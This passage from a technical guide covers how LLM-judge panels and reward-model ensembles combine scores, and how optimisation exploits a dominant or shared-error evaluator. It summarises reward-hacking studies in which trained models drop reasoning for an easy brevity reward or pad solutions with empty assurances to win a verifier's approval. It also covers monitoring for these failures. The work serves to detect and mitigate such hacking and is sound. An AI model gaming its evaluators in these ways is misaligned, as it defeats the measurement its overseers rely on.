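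A simple range check would remove nearly all of these outliers. If the correct score is 2, about 94% of the replacements fall outside the scale on any one attribute, and the chance that the replacements for all five attributes fall inside it is about one in a million. Real judges sometimes score outside the scale too, but not by much. The lowest score in the HelpSteer 2 data was −1 and the highest was 4.

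For bad scores within the scale, a simple model explains why the rules were so close. Suppose sound judges give exactly the right score, bad scores all miss it by the same amount D, and each score is bad with probability r. The average squared errors for a panel of three are

mean: D²(r + 2r²)/3

median: D²(3r² − 2r³)

The median has a lower error than the mean only when r, the share of bad scores, is below 1/6. If D is 3 points and 30% of scores are bad, the root mean square error is 1.20 for the mean and 1.39 for the median. At 3.4%, the average rate of parser failures on HelpSteer 3, the error is 0.33 for the mean and 0.17 for the median. A robust rule can therefore be well worth using at realistic failure rates, even if it does no better than the mean in a stress test at 30% or 40%.

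Real failures also tend to coincide. A 10% failure rate would produce two or more bad scores on 2.8% of answers if failures were independent, but on 8.8% under the beta formula from the previous section with the correlation of about 0.5 that Acharya and colleagues measured.

The biggest limitation for studying a dominant judge is that these faults fall on random judges rather than always on the same one. If a third of all scores from a panel of three are bad and they are spread at random, 26% of answers get two or more bad scores. If the bad scores all come from one judge, no answer gets more than one, and the median always stays within the range of the other two judges' scores. The pattern also matters for the mean, because errors on only some answers harm a ranking more than the same error on every answer.

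### Parser failures

Parser failures are the best-documented natural source of extreme scores, and their rate depends heavily on the task. Acharya and colleagues found none on UltraFeedback, and the worst judge on HelpSteer 2 failed on only 2.4% of answers. The 33% failure rate for Gemma-4B mentioned earlier came from HelpSteer 3.

The experiments excluded judges' natural failures from the clean runs and replaced them with injected bad scores in the other runs. If a judge naturally fails at rate f and the experiment replaces scores at rate r, the judge's true share of bad scores in those other runs is f + (1 − f)r. For Gemma-4B on HelpSteer 3, a nominal replacement rate of 10% produces about 40% bad scores.

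When a judge's reply has no readable score, a program can ask the judge again instead of entering a zero. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had five judges score 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm, and took medians. When their program can't find a score, it asks the same judge for a whole number from 0 to 10. If that fails, it asks for "low", "medium" or "high", which it converts to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. These retries supplied 2.2% of the 99,715 scores, and no request failed all three attempts.

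Retries avoid extreme scores but can still distort results. A judge that would have given 0.9 can give at most 0.4 on the last attempt, and the system flags an answer as critical at a median of 0.4. A default of zero would have been worse because zero means no harm on this scale, so a failed reading would make a dangerous answer look safe. On a quality scale, a default of zero makes a good answer look terrible.

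A developer can also treat the score as missing. Han and Kim (2026) did this in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, where five judges compared pairs of chatbot answers. Each judge produced 10,000 responses, of which at most four were unreadable. Refusals were more common, with 76 from Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Missing scores leave fewer judges on the affected answers, so the rule may behave differently there. Whichever method the developer chooses, the log should distinguish a failed reading from a real zero.

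### Making one judge persistently faulty

A developer can test for a dominant member by giving one judge the same fault on every answer. The closest published precedent is *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), which simulates judges that become too harsh, become too generous, avoid extreme scores, or shift all their scores up or down. These changes don't alter the judge's ranking of the answers, so they test for poor calibration but not for a judge that prefers the wrong answers.

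A fuller test could work like this:

1. Start with a log that has several answers to each prompt and quality labels for at least some of them. Record the winner for each prompt under every rule.
2. Choose one judge and alter all its scores in the same way. Leave the other judges' scores alone.
3. Run the altered scores through the whole pipeline, including range checks and normalisation, and record the new winners.
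4. Repeat with stronger faults, and then with each of the other judges as the faulty one.

One formula covers the main faults:

new score = m + a(s − m) + b + c × f + noise

Here s is the judge's original score and m is its average score for that prompt. Raising a above 1 widens the judge's scale, and b shifts every score by the same amount. The term c × f adds a bias towards some feature f, such as the answer's length. The noise has a mean of zero. A healthy judge has a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 and no added noise.

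The developer should first change one of these at a time, since each rule has different weaknesses. Combining a wide scale with heavy noise is a worthwhile next test, because that mixture is the most dangerous for the mean. Shuffling the judge's scores among the answers to each prompt is also a useful fault, because it removes the information in the scores while keeping their average and spread.

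Injected biases can be sized to match those measured in real judges. On UltraFeedback's scale from 1 to 5, Acharya and colleagues found that Claude models scored truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than GPT-4 did, while several small models scored higher than GPT-4 by similar amounts. In the medical panel, Gemma 3-27B gave an average harm score of 0.158, compared with 0.072 to 0.117 for the other four judges. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa also found that biases varied by type of harm. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores averaged 0.40 times the panel's for false or misleading information, but 1.52 times the panel's for psychological harm.

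Judges can also favor particular systems. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), a Qwen model tied for first on the MT-Bench benchmark when it judged itself but came last by consensus. A developer can simulate this bias by adding points only to one system's answers.

For each fault and rule, the developer should record:

- the share of prompts where the winner changes
- how much worse the new winner is, according to the labels
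- how often the panel picks the faulty judge's favorite
- the error in the combined scores

For a benchmark, the number of pairs of systems that swap places in the ranking can replace the first of these. *CyclicJudge* shows why rankings need their own check. On MT-Bench, three models came first depending on which of five judges scored them, but on another benchmark, MindEval, four of the five judges produced the same order.

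### Reading the results

In an idealised example, three judges compare a better answer with a worse one. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, and each judge alone prefers the better answer 84.1% of the time. One judge then develops an extreme fault. The table shows how often the panel still chooses the better answer under each rule.

| Fault in one judge | Mean | Median | Minimum | Majority vote |
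|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 93.2% | 91.0% | 93.2% |
| All scores far too low | 95.8% | 88.8% | 84.1% | 93.2% |
| All scores far too high | 95.8% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 93.2% |
| Very wide scale | 84.1% | 92.6% | 84.1% | 93.2% |
| Very wide scale and random order | 50.0% | 79.5% | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The mean of the two sound judges is right 92.1% of the time. Adding the faulty judge, when it has a very wide scale, lowers the mean's accuracy to 84.1%. This is exactly the faulty judge's own accuracy, so that judge effectively decides the panel's verdicts. The median of all three is right 92.6% of the time, so it still gains slightly from the faulty judge's scores.

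The rows for scores that are far too low or too high show why measuring score error isn't enough. A constant shift can give the mean a very large error without changing any winners. It changes the median much less, but the median then picks the better answer 4.4 points less often. A developer who recorded only score error would conclude that the median was safer here. That would be wrong for choosing between answers, but right for a system that compares scores with a fixed threshold, such as the medical panel's 0.4.

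A bias that depends on the answer harms even aggregation rules that ignore scale, such as majority vote. If the faulty judge gives the worse answer a bonus of three times the real difference in quality, the mean picks the better answer 50% of the time. Majority vote picks it 71.4% of the time, still much less often than the two sound judges would alone.

Han and Kim studied a real panel with one odd member. They compared five judges' verdicts with human votes on 4,000 pairs of answers and ranked nine systems. The best two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each ordered two of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the human ranking, while GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently. A majority vote of all five ordered four differently, so Luna didn't dominate the panel, but the panel still matched the human ranking less closely than its best two members did. Each human label was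 a single user's vote, and Luna's disagreement with those users doesn't prove that its verdicts were worse.

The importance of a changed winner depends on how much quality drops. A fault that changes the winner on 20% of prompts mostly affects near-ties if the new winners have almost the same quality labels, but the developer should fix the panel if the winner changes on only 5% and the new winners are much worse. With 400 prompts, a measured rate of 10% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so small differences between rules may be due to chance. Tests that use noise or shuffling also need several random repetitions.

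A rule that passes when each judge is made faulty in turn may still fail when two judges share a fault. The developer should repeat the test with correlated errors by giving two judges the same bias towards the same answers.

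## Training and selecting against an ensemble

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both search for answers with a high combined score, and they find answers that a member overrates as well as good ones. The more a member contributes to the variation in the combined score, the more the search exploits its mistakes. An imbalance that does little harm on a fixed set of answers can therefore do much more harm once a developer optimises against the panel.

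### What best-of-n selects for

Suppose the members' scores for answers to one prompt are jointly normal, and the developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest total. If an answer's total is z standard deviations above average, member i's expected score for it is ρᵢz standard deviations above average, where ρᵢ is the correlation between that member's scores and the total. The winning total is on average mₙ standard deviations above the mean, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Therefore

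winner's expected standing with member i = ρᵢ × mₙ

The value of mₙ is 1.03 for 4 answers, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64.

If an ensemble adds the scores of three independent members with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √27, or about 5.2. The members' correlations with the total are therefore 0.19, 0.19 and 0.96. Among 16 answers, the one with the highest total is expected to score 1.70 standard deviations above the mean on the third member and only 0.34 on each of the others. With equal spreads, it would score 1.02 above the mean on all three. Sampling 64 answers raises the unequal figures to 2.26 and 0.45, so the extra sampling mostly raises the score from the member that already dominates.

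A bloc of correlated members has a similar advantage. If three members have the same spread, but two have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent, the response with the highest mean score out of 16 is expected to score 1.53 standard deviations above average on each of the correlated members and 0.81 on the third.

Multiplying a member's standing by its standard deviation gives its gain in points, which equals its effective weight times the gain in the total. In the example with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5, the third member accounts for 93% of the gain. A member with a negative effective weight, like A or B in the running example, is expected to score the winner lower than an average answer.

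The same result holds for reinforcement learning under similar assumptions. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. If scores are jointly normal and training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, member i's average score rises by Cov(Sᵢ, T)/β, so its share of the total gain is again its effective weight.

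### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Now suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the three members' errors have standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5. If the answer with the highest total score is selected from 16, its quality is on average 0.88 points above the mean. Removing the third member raises this to 1.44, and using only one of the two more accurate members gives 1.25. When all three are used, the third member's score for the selected answer is on average 7.4 points above its true quality.

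In this model, quality still rises as n grows, but more slowly than it should. Quality can fall while the score rises only if some errors are more extreme than expected under a normal distribution, or if the search reaches answers unlike those the evaluators were trained on.

Suppose one ensemble member badly overrates one answer in 1,000. The chance that a sample includes such an answer is 1.6% for 16 answers and 63% for 1,000. Reinforcement learning can also make the model produce these answers more often. If one of three members overrates them by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean score rises by 0.3. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.03, the optimal policy multiplies their odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Their share of the model's answers then rises from 0.1% to about 96%, if all other answers score alike. Clipping scores to a fixed range doesn't prevent this, because the scores in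 this example already stay between 0 and 1.

GRPO's advantage depends only on the total score, so a large enough gain from one member outweighs lower scores from the others. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a method that computes a separate advantage for each quality and adds them with weights. Exploiting one quality then raises the total advantage only if its weighted gain exceeds the weighted losses on the other qualities. The same is true of a plain weighted sum of scores, so any extra protection must come from limiting the size of the gain, as within-prompt z-scores do.

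### Five reward models trained on noisy labels

In 2023, Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. They needed a known true score, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In the main experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

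They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, usually with 44 million parameters each. The five used the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data.

The best-of-n experiments sampled up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 75% with noisy labels and by about 30% with clean ones. With noisy labels, the mean eventually overoptimised, so its gold score fell as n grew, while the minimum and the variance penalty showed no such fall. But the practical difference between the three methods was small. At n = 12,500, answers chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single reward models 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

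The choice of rule mattered more in reinforcement learning, which was done with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. The table shows win rates against single reward models, with noisy labels.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
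| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation in PPO but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which removed much of the improvement. The failures were easy to see in the models' answers. A model trained on a single reward model, when asked for the airport closest to Seattle, wrote a long answer that kept repeating that the airport was a major hub.

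Validation loss did not show which ensemble members were exploitable. The member with the highest loss did not suffer overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did, so removing the member with the worst loss could have removed the safest one.

### Ensembles with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested a similar idea with human preference data. At each model size, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task to produce 25 reward models. They could then compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model.

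Averaging five separately pretrained reward models and choosing the best of up to 64 summaries produced the 90% win rate on Reddit summaries reported earlier, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. Averaging five models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds gave 87.3%, so varying only the fine-tuning seed provided less than half the gain from varying the pretraining seed.

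The aggregation rule made little difference. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse than the alternatives overall. With smaller reward models on the Reddit task, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation both did slightly better than the plain mean.

During reinforcement learning, the larger reward model used to judge the results sometimes gave lower scores even as the training objective improved. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles, where it occurred only with the smallest members.

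Some faults survived in every ensemble because its members shared them. The rise in list-formatted answers described earlier was one example. Summarisation models rewarded for quality also doubled the length of their summaries and copied passages twice as long from the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. If every member overrates an answer, its mean, median and minimum scores are all too high, and there is no disagreement to penalise.

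Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but underestimate uncertainty far from it. Training can push the model being trained into regions where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Why the two experiments reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative rules practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce it. Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of error that could occur in each experiment.

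Human preferences can teach five reward models the same bias, such as favouring lists or long answers, but randomly flipped labels are unlikely to because they don't consistently favour either. Coste and colleagues also used the gold model to define which answers were better. If that model overrated long answers, the experiment couldn't record the bias as an error.

Coste and colleagues also searched more, using 12,500 samples rather than 64. The expected maximum of 12,500 normal draws is about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3 for 64. The larger search gave averaging the ensemble's scores more opportunity to fail, which may help explain why conservative rules looked more useful in their experiments.

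Neither experiment directly tested a dominant evaluator. The members of each ensemble had the same architecture, the same preference data and similar accuracy, and neither team widened the spread of one member's scores or gave one member a systematic fault. The results show how well each aggregation rule handles differences between near-copies. They provide little evidence about a panel in which one judge's scores have five times the spread of the others', where the mean could do much worse than it did here.

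### How much search can exploit

The August 2026 paper *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives mathematical limits on this kind of exploitation. Its model of calibrated scores, described earlier, adds an offset and an error to true quality. In the simplest case, the error has a shared part c, which is the same for every member, and a private part u. With J members,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

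expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the variance of the members' scores for one answer, after removing prompt offsets. Adding members reduces private error, which is specific to each member, but not the error they share. Disagreement depends only on private error, so members can agree closely on an answer they all overrate.

No analysis of the scores alone can find the shared error. If every member gives lists an extra point, lists may really be one point better, or all the members may overrate them by one point, and the scores would be the same either way. To tell which, the developer needs outside evidence or an assumption like CARE's that quality is the strongest shared factor.

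The guarantees assume that the mean's error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For the best of n answers, the paper proves that

expected overstatement ≤ average offset + √(2v ln n)

expected loss of quality ≤ 2√(2v ln n)

The loss is the difference in quality between the best answer in the sample and the winner. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the n answers, whose expected value is at most √(2v ln n). For a worse answer to beat the best one, its error must be higher by at least the difference in quality, so the loss can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors. The offsets cancel, so they don't appear in the bound on the loss. Going from 16 answers to 256 raises the search terms by 41%.

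The same bounds hold for any fixed weights that add up to one, with v replaced by the corresponding value for the weighted error. Suppose three members have independent normal errors with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5. Equal weights give v = 3, and the bound on overstatement for 16 answers is 4.1 points, apart from offsets. Weighting each member in inverse proportion to its error variance gives v = 0.49 and a bound of 1.6 points. When errors are correlated, the best weights come from the inverse of their covariance matrix and may be negative, so a developer who wants only positive weights must add that constraint. Weights can't reduce an error that affects all members equally, because weights that add up to one leave it unchanged.

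In simulations of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and search budget, no average exceeded its bound. The bound on lost quality was very loose, since the actual loss was never more than 12% of it.

The main test with real evaluators used five reward models from three families and a small language model that wrote 32 answers to each math problem. Of 120 test problems, the plain mean chose a correct answer on 12 (10.0%). The minimum, a disagreement penalty and covariance-based weights each did so on 13 (10.8%), CARE on 11 (9.2%), and the best single evaluator on 9 (7.5%). With differences this small, the experiment couldn't distinguish the rules. There were also few correct answers to choose, because only about 3% of the model's answers were correct.

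The rules differed more clearly in how much they overstated their chosen answers. The best single evaluator overstated them by 0.104 more than the mean did, and covariance weighting was the only alternative that didn't overstate them more than the mean did. The full ensemble chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single member. The paper put all the evaluators on a common scale first, so these results don't show what happens when one evaluator's scores have a much wider spread.

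The guarantees are less useful for reinforcement learning. They still hold if each new answer depends on earlier scores, but only if the errors meet the same assumptions after every round of search. Models exploit evaluators by changing in ways that break these assumptions, and the paper excludes training where this happens.

### When the easiest reward takes over

The clearest recent cases of one member driving training come from ensembles whose rewards measure different things. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on math problems with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one that was easier to get. The easier reward went to answers under 200 tokens in one experiment and to any negative final answer in another, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows the share of held-out problems that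 each model solved in four attempts.

| Reward | Short answers, 1.7B | Short answers, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Mean of the two | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 90% weight on correctness | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Each normalised separately | 15.1% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
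| Minimum | 14.2% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 5.1% |
| Second reward only if correct | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

When the rewards were averaged, models rewarded for short answers stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess, about nine tokens long. Normalising each reward separately didn't help, so equalising the rewards' spread is not enough when one is much easier to earn.

Li and colleagues explain this using a simplified model of training with two strategies. One always earns the easy reward, and the other aims for the hard reward but sometimes fails. If each reward is worth one point and no answer can earn both, a hard strategy that succeeds 90% of the time averages 0.9 points, while the easy one always earns 1. They prove that GRPO ends up with the easy strategy here, even if it starts out favouring the hard one. The proof covers any rule for combining the rewards that treats them alike and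 gives a higher score for earning one than for earning neither.

Reducing the easy reward's weight often fails because GRPO scales up even small reward differences within a group. If eight answers are all wrong and only one is short, the short answer's advantage is √7, about 2.6, whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.01. The weight therefore has no effect on hard problems where every answer in the group is wrong.

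Taking the minimum fails for a different reason. The brevity reward acts as a veto, so a long correct solution scores zero, the same as a wrong one. The model earns reward only when a short guess happens to be right, which removes the incentive to work the problem out.

The rule in the last row multiplies the correctness reward by (1 + the second reward)/2. Wrong answers get 0, correct answers get 0.5, and correct answers that also earn the second reward get 1. The rule shortened answers by a third or more while keeping most of the accuracy. However, the developer must know which evaluator to trust. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model least, which was correctness in every test. But a judge that gives nearly every answer the same score might also change the model very little, so this method could pick a useless evaluator.

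In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. A 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three math benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5%. Their remedy shifts weight during training toward rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. With this remedy, accuracy rose to 60.7%.

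This remedy would be risky for a panel of judges, because it treats a low score as a sign that the model needs to improve. Suppose two judges average 0.8 and an overly harsh one averages 0.2. With the paper's default settings and equal stability and progress, the harsh judge would get about 77% of the total weight. The method also had much less to correct when the rewards were correlated scores from one reward model, where the average score was 78.9 with fixed weights and 79.5 with adaptive ones.

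CLIP was a weak evaluator in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generation. It picked the image people preferred only 60.3% of the time, compared with 72.9% for HPS, 87.6% for ICT and 88.5% for HP. Training on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised its score by 7.3% and ICT's by 6.2%, but lowered HPS's by 2.8% and HP's by 4.4%. ICT's score rose while HPS's fell, even though ICT was more accurate, so an accurate evaluator can still miss the particular fault that training exploits.

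### Four judges with a shared weakness

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a model on grade-school math without showing it or its evaluator the correct answers. The reward was the log probability that the evaluator, a language model, would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued long enough, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

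They then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the model itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. Like the log-sigmoid transform, this gives each evaluator a near-veto. If three assign "Yes" a probability of 99% and one assigns it 1%, the average is the same as if all four had assigned it 31%. Accuracy still collapsed, because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

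Giving a single evaluator a small share of the correct answers worked better than adding three more judges. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable. With correct answers on only 1%, accuracy fell slightly.

### Slowing training where members disagree

Instead of lowering the score of a disputed answer, a developer can make the model more reluctant to change how often it writes that answer. Banerjee and colleagues do this by multiplying the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its scores. For a similar objective, they show that the best policy gives answer y a probability proportional to

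π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / (βσ²(y)))

where π₀ is the starting model's probability, R is the mean score and σ² is the variance. Doubling the variance halves the effect of the score on the exponent.

In a simulation by Banerjee and colleagues with three possible answers, ordinary optimisation ended up worse than the starting policy 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for variance-aware optimisation. They also trained 80 policies with each method for several combinations of language and reward models. The variance-aware policies' true rewards varied less from run to run.

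The method can limit a dominant member whose extreme score creates a large variance, but it has no effect on errors that all members share. The members' scores also need comparable zero points, because constant offsets like those in the ten reward models described earlier would slow training even when the models agreed on which answer was better.

### What to monitor during training

The developer should log each member's average score at every training step. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The total alone would have looked like a large improvement, and a developer checking every 50 steps could have missed the change until it was complete.

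Dividing each member's gain by the gain in the total shows which member is driving training. In that example, accuracy contributed −32% and the other two rewards together contributed 132%. This complements effective weights, because the cumulative gain still shows how much a reward contributed even once every answer earns it. If one judge's effective weight in a panel rises sharply, that is a reason to read the answers that judge has started to favour.

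Average scores can hide individual answers that got worse. Ba and colleagues therefore report the share of images that beat a baseline on all four of their scorers, and the share that lose on all four. With their method, only 17.1% of images beat the baseline on all four. A developer can compute the same figures for text by comparing the current model's answers with the starting model's on a fixed set of prompts.

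Growing disagreement between ensemble members is another warning sign. When Coste and colleagues trained on the ensemble's mean reward with noisy labels, the variance between members rose about 2.5 times, compared with about 20% with the variance penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models' rankings of new answers became less similar during training, especially with a weak KL penalty. Stable disagreement doesn't prove that training is safe, because errors the members share don't increase it.

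To detect shared errors, the developer needs an evaluator that is not used in the reward. It should differ from the ensemble members in both pretraining and preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues' larger reward model, trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, detected less reward hacking than a separate language model did. Simple measures such as answer length, the share of lists and the amount of copied text can also reveal a bias before the held-out evaluator does.

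| What the log shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One member supplies nearly all the gain | That member dominates, or its reward is easier to earn |
| One member rises while the others fall | The model is exploiting that member, or it has found a real trade-off |
| All members rise but the held-out evaluator falls | The members share an error, or the held-out evaluator is wrong |
| All scores rise along with length or list use | Every evaluator may share the bias |

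The held-out evaluator can be wrong too. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that noise in a reference evaluator looks exactly like an error shared by all the ensemble members. In the paper, the scores of two reference reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The developer should use problems with checkable answers where possible, and otherwise have people label a small sample from each stage of training.

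Saving checkpoints lets the developer undo a collapse. Ba and colleagues use a vision-language model to look for early signs of damage in the images, then remove the scorer responsible and return to an earlier checkpoint. Removing the scorer without going back may not be enough, since they found that training was hard to recover once the damage was significant. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score from the held-out evaluator favours checkpoints which that evaluator overrates, so the final result should be measured with a different evaluator or fresh human labels.
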